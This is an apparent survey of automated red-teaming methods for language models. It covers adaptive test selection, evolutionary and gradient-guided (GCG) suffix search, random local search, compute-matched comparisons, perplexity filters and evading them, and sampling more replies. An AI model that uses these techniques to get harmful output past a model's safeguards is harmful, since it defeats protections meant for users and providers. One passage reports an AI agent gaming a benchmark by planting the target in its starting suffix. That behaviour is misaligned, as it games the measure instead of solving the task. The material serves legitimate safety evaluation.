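Archive-based search aims to fill every cell. A tester with a small budget may prefer to follow up weaknesses already found while still checking other areas. Zhang, Lv and colleagues do this in CART (Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming), which they ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and five other recent models.

CART first tests each of its 12 risk categories once. After that, it mostly chooses categories by Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing trials between options with unknown success rates. For each category with $f$ failures in $n$ tests, it draws a random number from a $\text{Beta}(f+1,\ n-f+1)$ distribution, then tests the category with the highest number next. Suppose one category has 5 failures in 20 tests. A category with one test and no failures has a 54% chance of getting a higher number, because its distribution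 is still wide. After 20 tests with no failures, its chance is 1%.

In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found no failures and the thirteenth found one. Of the 87 tests after the opening round, 58 went to the two weakest categories. The other ten categories shared 29, so each had about four tests including the opening round. Even if those four were independent and all passed, the 95% upper bound on a category's failure rate would be 53%.

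Kimi K2.6 failed between 0% and 5.5% of the time on stored test prompts, depending on which of seven models was the judge. The adaptive runs, which covered all 49 combinations of attacker and judge, had higher failure rates, between 8% and 77%. Zhang, Lv and colleagues state that these rates describe what the search found, not how often failures occur in use.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from adapting. The fixed condition had no attacker model, while in the adaptive condition a strong model both rewrote the tests and learned from earlier results. The choice of attacker explained 74% of the variation between the 49 runs. Failure rates averaged 58% with GPT-5.5 as the attacker and between 13% and 26% with each of the other six models. A fairer control would let the same attacker rewrite the same number of tests without seeing any results. CART's developers leave a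 matched-budget comparison with randomly expanded test sets to future work and give no confidence intervals.

### Evolution against sampling at equal token cost

A control of this kind exists for program search, where a language model writes programs and an automatic scorer ranks them. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) compares three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five optimization tasks. The results concern the quality of the best program found, not red-teaming.

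Researchers usually compare evolutionary search with independent sampling by giving each the same number of candidate programs. But an evolutionary prompt contains the program to be improved and part of the archive, so each candidate uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens. The prompt for an independent sample contains only the task description, so each candidate uses 4,000 to 6,000. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling can produce about six times as many candidates.

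At equal token cost, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of task and system, and in one of those sampling was slightly ahead. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, the advantage was 23% to 28%. That problem asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle formed by any three of them as large as possible. Improving a good solution kept producing gains on that task, whereas on the others a fresh attempt was almost as good. By the end of the comparison, sampling had nearly stopped improving but evolution had not, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution more.

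Faulty scoring distorted the results more than the choice of budget unit did. On a scheduling task, one evolved program appeared to be five times better than sampling because the scorer accepted it even though it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. After Oved and colleagues checked that programs did the whole task, the advantage fell to 2%. With incomplete programs removed, switching from equal candidates to equal tokens reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7%.

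The sixfold cost ratio may not hold for red-teaming, where prompts are usually much shorter than programs. The scoring problem is likely to occur there too, because evolutionary search breeds from whatever scores well. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit. Evolutionary search can multiply one of a judge's mistakes until it fills the population, whereas independent sampling leaves mistakes at their natural frequency.

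### Discovery curves and unseen species

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct failures found against the number of tests. It rises quickly at first and flattens as repeats become more common. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, describe a rule for stopping software tests based on the curve's slope, such as quitting when a fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. A curve may flatten only because the method cannot find the failures that remain. Wei and colleagues report that their search kept finding new vulnerabilities after the other methods had levelled off.

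Ecologists face a similar question when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (2018) applied their statistics to software testing by treating each branch of code, or each bug, as a species. Its central tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes. If $f_1$ species have appeared exactly once in $n$ tests, the probability that the next test reveals a new species is approximately

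$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is because any of the $n$ tests could have come last. The last test reveals a new species only if that species appeared in no other test, which is true for $f_1$ of the $n$ tests. If 1,000 random prompts produce 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them once each, the next prompt has about a 1.2% chance of producing a new kind. The formula doesn't show whether that 1.2% belongs to one unseen kind or is spread across thousands of very rare ones.

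The estimator can also be useful when a search has found no failures. A first bug would be a new species, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the chance of any new species as an upper bound on the chance of a bug. If a million inputs cause no crash and reach 50 branches only once each, the estimated bound is 0.005%.

Language models have no branches to count, so a tester would have to group the outputs into species, and the result depends on the grouping. Almost all species appear only once if every different wording counts as its own species, which puts the estimate close to 100%. If all polite answers count as one species, a harmful answer in a polite tone is not new, and the bound no longer applies to it.

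The formula can also give wrong estimates when one test reveals several species at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a long, unexplored section of code. The number of branches seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability becomes 10.21, above the maximum of 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such branch, and the three they find give an estimate of 3%. In tests on eight real programs, this reduced the median error to about a fifth. A red-team tester should likewise count outputs rather than failures when one output can break several rules.

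### When the search adapts

Good–Turing assumes that every test comes from the same distribution, but an evolutionary search changes the distribution by design. In the example above, 12 kinds of failure appeared once. An evolutionary search would mutate the 12 prompts that produced them, and might soon produce each failure again. Then $f_1$ would be zero, and so would the estimated chance of finding anything new, even though the search had only repeated failures it had already found. The real chance may even have risen, because mutating those 12 prompts can lead to other kinds of failure.

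Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this effect adaptive bias. Greybox fuzzers save any input that reaches new code and mutate it further, much as an evolutionary red-team search saves its successes. The researchers found that ordinary estimators substantially understate the remaining risk. A campaign might have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk level these estimators indicate.

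Two corrections rely on a fuzzer's distribution changing only when it saves a new input. The Reset estimator counts only the species seen once since a recent change. The Mean Local estimator makes an estimate for each saved input, then averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. Lee and Böhme tested both on eight programs. Reset's estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Mean Local's were too high, typically by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. Counting runs instead of branches cut Mean Local's error by 55% to 97% on four of the programs, but by less than a quarter on the other four. Mean Local is the safer of the two because it overestimates the risk, but neither is accurate enough to certify that the risk is low.

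A third proposal is to wait until the number of species seen once equals the number seen twice, on the theory that feedback has little influence by then. The existing proof covers only equally likely species. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan to test the idea on programs whose reachable code is known exactly. A red-team search could meet the condition artificially by reproducing some of its own one-off findings.

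A simpler remedy is to freeze the archive and the mutation rules, draw a thousand new prompts from them independently, and apply Good–Turing to those alone. The estimate holds for the frozen generator, but not for what the search might find once it starts adapting again. The tester can also treat each complete campaign as one sample. If 3 of 20 fresh campaigns each found a kind of failure that no other campaign found, a twenty-first has about a 15% chance of finding a new one.

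## How does gradient-guided token search work, and how much does the gradient help?

An evolutionary search over tokens mutates them at random. A tester who has the model's weights can instead use a gradient to guess which replacements will help. The guess is rough, and in an equal-budget comparison on Llama 2 7B, a search without the gradient succeeded about as often.

### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

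Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). They used a 20-token suffix and ran the search for 500 steps. Each step works as follows:

1. Run the model on the request, the current suffix and the target opening, and compute the token-forcing loss.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss, which gives an estimated change in loss for every possible replacement at every position.
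3. At each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest estimated reduction, for 5,120 candidates in all.
4. Draw 512 of these candidates at random and run the model on each resulting suffix to find its exact loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest exact loss and start the next step from it.

The published algorithm doesn't compare the best of its 512 candidates with the suffix it replaces, so the loss can rise if all of them are worse. A full run makes 256,000 exact tests for one request.

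The gradient takes up very little of this budget. If computing a gradient takes about twice as much computation as running the model, the first two parts of a step together take about as much as three exact tests, or less than 1% of the total. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, also identify the exact tests as the most time-consuming part. The main burden for a tester is that computing the gradient requires white-box access and extra memory.

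GCG uses the same gradient estimate as an earlier method, AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its tests over all the positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 tests per step and tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat output exact harmful strings. AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of the strings and GCG on 57%. Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, use gradients to optimize a continuous version of the prompt, and they produced none of the strings. All four methods had gradients, so the large differences came from how they used them.

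### The first-order approximation

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_{\text{new}}$ the embedding of its replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. GCG estimates the effect of the replacement as

$$\text{change in loss} \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot g.$$

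The formula assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate however far the embedding moves, so a large jump can mislead it.

For example, suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and that the loss is $(x-1)^2 + y^2$. The current token is at $(0, 0)$, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is $(-2, 0)$. The search has two possible replacements:

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Exact change in loss |
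|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| B | (2, 3) | −4 | +9 |

The gradient ranks B first, although A is the best possible replacement and B makes the loss ten times as high. The estimate includes B's movement along $x$ but omits its movement along $y$, which causes the whole increase.

The exact test catches this mistake. GCG would measure B's loss, find that it is 10, and choose another candidate, so the wrong ranking would waste only one of 512 tests. The mistake does more harm if tokens like B fill the shortlist and push A off it, because the search then never tests A at that step.

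### How well does the gradient rank replacements?

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, measured how often highly ranked replacements help. They were searching for prompts that strongly activate chosen features inside the open model Gemma 2 2B, not red-teaming it. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activations that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. For 50 features, they revisited saved GCG runs, drew new replacements from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens, and recorded the rank of each one that improved the prompt.

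Tokens ranked near the top of the 1,024 were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, although the biggest improvements clustered near the top.

On this task, the gradient was useful for choosing a shortlist of tokens, but a poor guide to which tokens on it were best. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so all of the candidates came from the top 0.4% of the gradient's ranking. When the researchers drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, the better-ranked ones improved the prompt more often. GCG draws its candidates uniformly from the shortlist, so it doesn't rely on the order within it.

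The shortlist can still leave out good tokens. Cardoso and colleagues also tried replacements to which the model assigned high probability in context. Many of the replacements that helped ranked at the very bottom by gradient, so GCG would never have tested them. Most of these low-ranked tokens were punctuation and formatting.

Nobody has shown that the ranking is equally flat when the goal is to make a model break its rules. A feature may respond to only one or two tokens, which makes the search unusually hard, whereas many different suffixes can raise the probability that the model will begin its reply by agreeing.

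### Repairing the ranking

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) first keeps the replacement tokens whose movement is best aligned with the downhill direction, then favours those with the largest estimated reduction. In the example above, A lies exactly downhill and B is 56 degrees off, so A now ranks ahead of B. But a third token at $(3, 0)$ would also lie exactly downhill, and the method would still rank it above A because its estimated change is −6. Its exact change is +3 because it overshoots the minimum.

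TAO-Attack succeeded on 100% of requests against Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 54% for GCG. Xu and colleagues report that the new ranking raised success rates and reduced the number of steps in separate tests, but the attack also uses a different loss. A better ranking isn't necessary to reach 100% on this model, since an earlier variant called I-GCG did so with the old ranking, after changes to the target text, the starting suffix and the number of tokens replaced at once.

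*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead tests a less strict search, which draws the shortlist at random, favoring better-ranked tokens, and sometimes continues from a suffix that isn't the best in its batch. On Llama 3.2 1B, the share of outputs without a refusal phrase rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the share that GPT-4o judged harmful hardly changed.

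Zhao and colleagues kept GCG's shortlist and added a second filter. A much smaller model, GPT-2, computes the loss for all 512 candidates, and the target model computes it for a small sample of them. The more closely the two models' losses agree on the sample, the fewer of the candidates GPT-2 ranks best are tested on the target model. On Llama 2 7B Chat, steps ran 3.5 times faster and the success rate rose from 69% to 81%, where any output without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The researchers suspect that the filter helped by adding randomness, in which case always taking the best of 512 candidates may be too greedy.

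If the ranking were critical to GCG, a less accurate gradient should make GCG perform worse. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal activations, then ran GCG with the predicted gradients instead of the real ones. The runs were short, with ten-token suffixes and 25 steps, and covered 320 requests from HarmBench.

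| Model | GCG with real gradients | GCG with predicted gradients | Random suffix, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 5.9% |

The differences between real and predicted gradients are well within the margins of error of about four to six percentage points either way. An approximate shortlist seems to be good enough when an exact test follows. These results don't show that GCG can do without gradients, because the formula was learned from real ones and each suffix in the last column was a single random draw. A fairer control would test many random replacements at each step and keep the best.

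### Random local search

Random local search uses token probabilities but no gradients. How much it loses by dropping the gradient depends on how common good replacements are. If 1% of all single-token replacements lower the loss, a random batch of 512 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one. A gradient that made good replacements five times as common in the batch would give the search more of them to choose from, but would barely raise its chance of finding one. If only one replacement in 10,000 lowers the loss, a random batch has a 5% chance of containing one, and the same gradient would raise that to 23%. A gradient should therefore be most useful with small batches, or late in a search when few improvements are left.

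Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, showed how far random local search could get against the models of the time. They placed each request in a hand-written template and added a 25-token suffix. Each step changed a few neighbouring tokens and kept the change if it made the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen agreeable word. A run could last 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts. GPT-4 judged the results on 50 requests:

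| Model | Template alone | With random local search | With a carried-over starting suffix as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

In the last column, the search for a harder request began from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one. On Llama 2, this doubled the success rate. It also made the search faster, because many of the carried-over suffixes were already close to working. Such a search depends on an earlier one, so a tester can't count it as a separate campaign.

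Starting points affect gradient-guided search too. Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix for 25 requests, adding each request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the suffix worked on 84% of 100 requests that the search had not used. When they ran a separate search for each of 100 requests, 56% succeeded. The two sets of requests differed, and the shared suffix took more computation to find, but the gap suggests that many of the separate searches failed even though a working suffix existed.

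Chance also affects GCG's results. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it repeatedly from the same starting prompt, the best and worst runs typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation that ordinary text had produced for the same feature. The runs had settled on different prompts that were hard to improve by replacing a single token.

The template sometimes mattered more than the search. Against R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG suffixes, the standard template with random local search and a carried-over start reached 12%. A different template, which included an example for the model to imitate, reached 90% with no search at all. A tester who varied only the suffix would have concluded that R2D2 was fairly safe.

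Random local search also has trouble with noisy scores. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and the returned probabilities still varied. Because of this noise, a search can keep a change that only seemed to help. They found that the noise made the search less effective but did not stop it from working. An outside tester can't run this search directly on a model that returns no probabilities, such as GPT-6.2.

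### 250,000 evaluations each

Among the studies above that ran a separate search for each request, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B ranges from 17% in Ciosek and colleagues' short runs to 69% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The studies used different step counts, requests and judges, so a tester can't compare two methods using success rates from separate papers.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compared GCG with random local search under the same conditions. Each method optimized a 20-token suffix with no hand-written template, using 250,000 loss evaluations, about as many as in GCG's original settings. Each then had one attempt at producing a failure. Random local search succeeded on 42 ± 4% of the requests and GCG on 45 ± 5%.

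The ranges overlap, so the experiment found no clear benefit from the gradient, though it could have missed a modest one. It also tested only one model, released in 2023, at one large budget. The gradient might well make a visible difference with a smaller budget of a few thousand evaluations.

Adding a selection step after random local search improved it much more. The full method, RAILS, saves every suffix it tests. At the end it picks 100 of them, half with the lowest losses and half from randomly chosen points in the run. The model writes a full reply to each, a classifier checks the replies, and up to 20 of the successful suffixes go into the final attack. RAILS also uses a modified loss.

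| Method on Llama 2 7B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain random local search | 42 ± 4% |
| GCG | 45 ± 5% |
| RAILS | 80 ± 2% |
| RAILS without the modified loss | 77 ± 1% |
| RAILS with one final attempt instead of up to 20 | 78 ± 3% |

Removing the modified loss or the extra attempts lowered the success rate by only two or three points, so most of the gain came from choosing which suffixes to try in full. In a separate test, picking all 100 suffixes by lowest loss succeeded on about 78% of requests, compared with 86% for the mixture. The lowest-loss suffixes did worse because they were often near-copies of one another.

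RAILS had 100 full replies to choose from and GCG had none, so the gap between 80% and 45% doesn't reflect only the difference between random and gradient-guided search. GCG also tests hundreds of suffixes per step and could save them in the same way, but the experiment did not test this. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) moves in this direction. It leaves the GCG step unchanged, runs many short searches, and changes how the search decides which of their suffixes to keep and continue.

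Selection also takes little compute. A hundred replies of up to 512 tokens add at most 51,200 generated tokens, plus the compute for the classifier, whereas 250,000 loss evaluations would process 12.5 million tokens even if the prompt were only 50 tokens long.

Another practical advantage of dropping the gradient is that random local search can optimize a suffix on several unrelated models at once. It only needs to add their losses, whereas gradients over different vocabularies can't simply be added. Nurlanov and colleagues used this method to attack closed models that they could not search directly. Against Gemini 1.5 Pro, suffixes optimized on Llama 2 alone succeeded on 32% of requests, compared with 51% for those optimized on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen. Against GPT-4 Turbo, however, suffixes optimized on all three models did slightly worse than those optimized on Llama 2 alone, succeeding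 on 12% of requests rather than 15%.

### A target opening is not a failure

Trying suffixes in full helps because a low loss doesn't guarantee a failure. Sometimes the model doesn't even produce the target opening. The token-forcing loss scores each target token as if the model had already written the earlier ones, so a suffix can score well on later tokens that the model will never reach. Suppose the target has three tokens:

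| Suffix | Probabilities of the three target tokens | Loss | Output under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.94 | A refusal, whose first token has a probability of 0.6 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.53 | The target opening |

Both methods would rank suffix A above suffix B, although only B works. The modified loss in RAILS corrects this by adding a large penalty once the model's own output differs from the target. This change gained only about three points, which suggests that most of the difficulty has other causes.

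More often, the model may write the opening and still not fail. Xu and colleagues describe replies that begin agreeably and then refuse, and others that continue with harmless content, such as code that names a dangerous function but implements it safely. Their loss first penalizes refusals that follow the opening. Once the model produces the opening reliably, the loss penalizes whatever harmless continuation the model is currently writing. This steers the search away from suffixes that score well on the original loss but don't cause a failure.

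Checking for refusal phrases misses much of this gap. When Tan and colleagues ran standard GCG on AdvBench requests, 93.3% of the outputs from Qwen2.5-0.5B contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o classified only 62.6% as harmful. The figures for Llama 3.2 1B were 68.7% and 39.9%. The phrase check didn't work on GPT-OSS-20B because the model rarely used the listed phrases in its written reasoning. GPT-4o classified 4.0% of that model's outputs as harmful. The researchers conclude that larger models resist GCG better, but the evidence for an effect of size is weak because the three models come from different developers and each search made only about 20,000 exact tests, less than a tenth of GCG's original budget.

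A better optimizer helps less when its target is only a proxy for the real goal. In Zou and colleagues' exact-string task, success means producing the target itself, and GCG beat AutoPrompt by 54 percentage points on Llama 2 7B Chat. When the goal was any reply that complied with a harmful request, both methods still optimized for a set opening to the reply, and GCG's lead fell to 11 points. The second task is also easier for AutoPrompt, so the proxy may not explain the whole difference.

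Optimizing a suffix for longer can make it less effective on models that weren't used in the search. In one run, Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on four open models and periodically tested it on others. Success on the other models rose during the first half of the run and then fell, even as the loss on the original four kept dropping, so a tester who saved only the final suffix would have discarded better ones. Nurlanov and colleagues found a similar pattern with suffix length. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model used for the search, but those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to closed models.

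The proxy can also miss failures. A model can comply with a request without using the target opening, and a suffix that causes such a reply may have a high loss. Both GCG and random local search would then discard the suffix without generating the reply. A tester who saves suffixes from the whole run may find some of these cases by generating full replies for a sample that includes high-loss suffixes.

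## Which method finds the most failures for the same cost?

GCG and random local search performed almost equally well on Llama 2 when each had 250,000 loss evaluations. They were simple to compare because both use nearly all their budget on loss evaluations. A template attack never computes a loss, and an attacker model that rewrites prompts does much of its computation outside the target model. Comparing methods like these requires a common budget unit, and the choice of unit can decide which method looks most efficient.

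### How the unit changes the answer

Ehghaghi and colleagues give formulas for the cost of one step of each attack they ran. A template query makes the target model write one reply. A GCG step in their set-up runs the target on 128 candidate suffixes, computes a gradient, which they charge as three more runs, and then writes a reply. Suppose that a request and its suffix take up 100 tokens and a reply takes up 250. The formulas charge a template query only for the reply, so leaving out the judge it costs 250 tokens. The GCG step costs

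$$(128 + 3) \times 100 + 250 = 13{,}350 \text{ tokens}.$$

| Unit | One template query | One GCG step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies from the target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens processed by the target | 250 | 13,350 | 53 |
| Tokens processed by the target and a judge of the same size | 2,250 | 15,350 | 7 |

These figures are only illustrative. The last row assumes that the judge reads 2,000 tokens for each verdict, about the average in the researchers' experiments. Including the judge narrows the gap because it adds the same amount to both methods' totals. A tester who runs GCG can widen the gap again by judging only the final suffix.

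Multiplying the number of tokens by twice the number of parameters gives the FLOPs. For a model with eight billion parameters, the template query takes 4 trillion FLOPs and the GCG step takes 214 trillion, excluding the judge. The same number of FLOPs can take much longer in one case than another, because a model can process many candidate suffixes in parallel but writes a reply one token at a time. A tester can avoid much of this slowdown by generating many replies at once.

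FLOP counts also exclude any work people did before the search began. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, point out that an attack that looks up ready-made jailbreaks in a list would seem to require no compute. They add that developers are likely to patch such jailbreaks in newer models, so this advantage may not last.

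### Forcing random tokens

The widest comparison at a fixed number of FLOPs is *Claudini*, which benchmarks 33 published methods at $10^{17}$ FLOPs per run. Each method had to find a 15-token suffix that makes a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The prompt contained no request, so knowing how models refuse did not help. The score was the mean token-forcing loss on five open models with two to eight billion parameters.

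| Method | Type | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM | Gradient-guided token search | 3.23 |
| GCG | Gradient-guided token search | 4.43 |
| AutoPrompt | Gradient-guided token search | 9.24 |
| LLS | Genetic search | 10.51 |
| PRS | Random local search | 12.33 |
| RAILS | Random local search | 13.01 |
| Best-of-N, adapted to hill-climbing | Random local search | 15.73 |
| COLD-Attack | Gradient search over a continuous version of the suffix | 17.77 |

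The size of these losses suggests that they are averages per token rather than sums. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.4 on each target token. On Llama 2, GCG reached 4.15, while PRS and RAILS finished at 9.82 and 11.11, so the two random searches had achieved very little. Even a loss of 3.23 corresponds to a probability of only about 4% for a typical target token, so the best untuned method was usually far from making the model produce the whole target.

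Using gradients did not guarantee a good result. The three methods with the highest losses all use gradients, and AutoPrompt, which uses the same gradient estimate as GCG, had about twice GCG's loss.

Tuning also mattered. An automatic tuner ran 100 trials on Qwen2.5-7B for each of 25 methods. Tuning lowered GCG's mean loss from 4.43 to 3.26, almost level with the best untuned method. It raised the mean loss of ADC, another gradient method, from 4.47 to 6.03, because the new settings helped on Qwen but did badly on Llama 2. All twelve tuned methods with published results use gradients, so the benchmark does not show how much tuning would help a random search.

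AI agents then wrote new algorithms for the same task, mostly by combining and tuning existing ones, and the best reached a mean loss of 1.85. The suffix was longer than the target, so one agent, running GPT-5.5, began its search with the target already in the suffix. Its loss on Qwen fell to 0.04, versus 0.24 for the best agent-written algorithm that did not use this shortcut. The researchers excluded the result from their main comparison because the improvement came from the starting point rather than a better search.

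The benchmark leaves out other advantages that these methods have in red-teaming. It runs PRS, the random local search that Andriushchenko and colleagues used, without the hand-written template, ready-made starting suffixes or judge. It also removes the judge from Best-of-N and the refusal penalty from TAO-Attack's loss. The ranking therefore applies to token optimizers on an exact-output task, and a tester can't use it to predict which complete attack will succeed on the most requests.

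### Breaking half of the requests

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested complete attacks on harmful requests. For each attack and model, they plotted the share of requests broken against the average computation spent per request, and called the result a risk-compute curve. The search on each request stops as soon as the judge reports a failure, so easy requests add little to the average. From each curve, they read how much computation the attack needed to break half the requests. The table gives this figure in trillions of FLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

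| Target model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 20 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 (94%) | 39 (97%) | 400 (73%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO version | 41 (67%) | 80 (75%) | 521 (52%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 25 (83%) | 45 (75%) | 189 (67%) |

On all nine models that the researchers attacked directly, templates needed the smallest budget to reach a 50% success rate. The same was true on a second set of requests, which partly overlapped with the first. On several models, however, PAIR had succeeded on more requests than the templates after ten steps.

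Part of the increase for GCG comes from measuring search effort in FLOPs. The larger Qwen2.5 model in the table has about 15 times as many parameters as the smaller one, so each GCG step takes about 15 times as many FLOPs even if the model is no harder to break. The FLOPs needed to reach 50% rose twentyfold for GCG. They rose only 2.8 times for templates, partly because the formula includes a judge whose size stays the same.

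Ten steps is also a very short run for GCG, which tested 1,280 suffixes per request instead of the standard 256,000. Each step replaces one token, so ten steps can change at most half of a 20-token suffix. A longer run would probably break more requests, but it would not make GCG the method that reaches 50% on the smallest budget, because its ten steps had already used more than the templates needed to get there. The experiment can't show how many requests GCG would break that the templates never would.

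PAIR's success rates may be too high. The judge compared each reply with the rewritten prompt instead of the original request, so it could miss a change of subject. In one published example, nine rounds of rewriting turned a request about pirated downloads into one about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless reply as a model failure.

Testing with only the most efficient method can hide a change in the model. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. PAIR's success rate was 98% on the original and 75% on the SafeRL version, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute this to the training prompts, which were in natural language and unlike GCG's suffixes. A tester who used only PAIR would have reported that the model had improved, without finding that it had become more vulnerable to GCG.

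### Adding a filter for strange text

Random local search did much better when Boreiko and colleagues tested it on ten open models than it did in the *Claudini* benchmark. They ran five attacks on 300 harmful requests, with a system prompt that told the model to be safe. PRS, the random local search, succeeded on 89% of the requests on average. GCG succeeded on 28%, AutoDAN (a genetic search) on 22%, PAIR on 13%, and BEAST (which builds a suffix token by token) on 10%.

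PRS did better than GCG even though it tested at most 100,000 suffixes per request and GCG tested up to 256,000. But PRS used a hand-written template and a ready-made starting suffix, while GCG added a suffix to the bare request. PRS could also submit up to ten suffixes to the judge. These advantages may well explain most of the difference, because GCG was about as good as random local search when neither had a template.

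Many suffixes from GCG and PRS are strings that people would hardly ever write, so a provider could try to filter them out. Boreiko and colleagues built a filter from the pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. For a window of $W$ tokens, the filter calculates the perplexity

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{W} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/(W-1)},$$

where $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ is how often token $w_n$ follows $w_{n-1}$ in the text. If every token has a 1% chance of following the one before it, the perplexity is 100. The filter rejects a prompt if any window of eight tokens has a perplexity above 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

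| Attack | No filter | With filter | With filter, after adapting the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 3% or less on each model | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter moved PRS from first place to last. When the researchers restricted each attack to inputs that pass the filter, PRS returned to first place. A tester who ran the original PRS against a filtered model would therefore record no failures, even though a slightly modified search would find many.

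Filters also affect how much computation an attack takes. On Llama 2 7B, the filter lowered PRS's success rate on 50 requests from 90% to 62% and raised the median computation from $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ to $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. A different filter, which measured perplexity with Llama 2 itself, led to the same 62% success rate but raised the median to $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. A tester with a budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs might conclude that the second filter gives much better protection, even though an attacker with a larger budget would succeed on just as many requests against either one.

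### One more step or ninety more replies

A tester with a fixed budget can use it to improve a prompt or to draw more replies to the prompt already found. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, calculated that one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes about as much computation as 90 replies of 256 tokens. If a step costs $C_{\text{opt}}$ and a reply costs $C_{\text{sample}}$, a tester who takes $T$ steps and then draws $n$ replies has to keep within the budget $B$:

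$$T \cdot C_{\text{opt}} + n \cdot C_{\text{sample}} \le B.$$

Suppose that after nine steps each reply has a 2% chance of being a failure. Ninety replies then have an 84% chance of including at least one failure. If the tester instead takes a tenth step and draws a single reply, that step would have to raise the chance of failure from 2% to 84% to match that, which replacing one token will rarely do.

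Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 harmful requests and drew up to 50 replies to each optimized prompt.

| Target model | GCG, one reply | GCG, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 6% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence | 3% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when the tester draws one reply per request but less safe with 50, so even a ranking of models can depend on that number.

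Ordinary GCG draws one reply at the end of its optimization. Drawing 100 to 200 replies after far fewer optimization steps matched its success rate with the least computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, this took less than a hundredth of the computation ordinary GCG used. A later version of the study, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), reports that drawing more replies also more than doubled the measured harm at a fixed computation budget.

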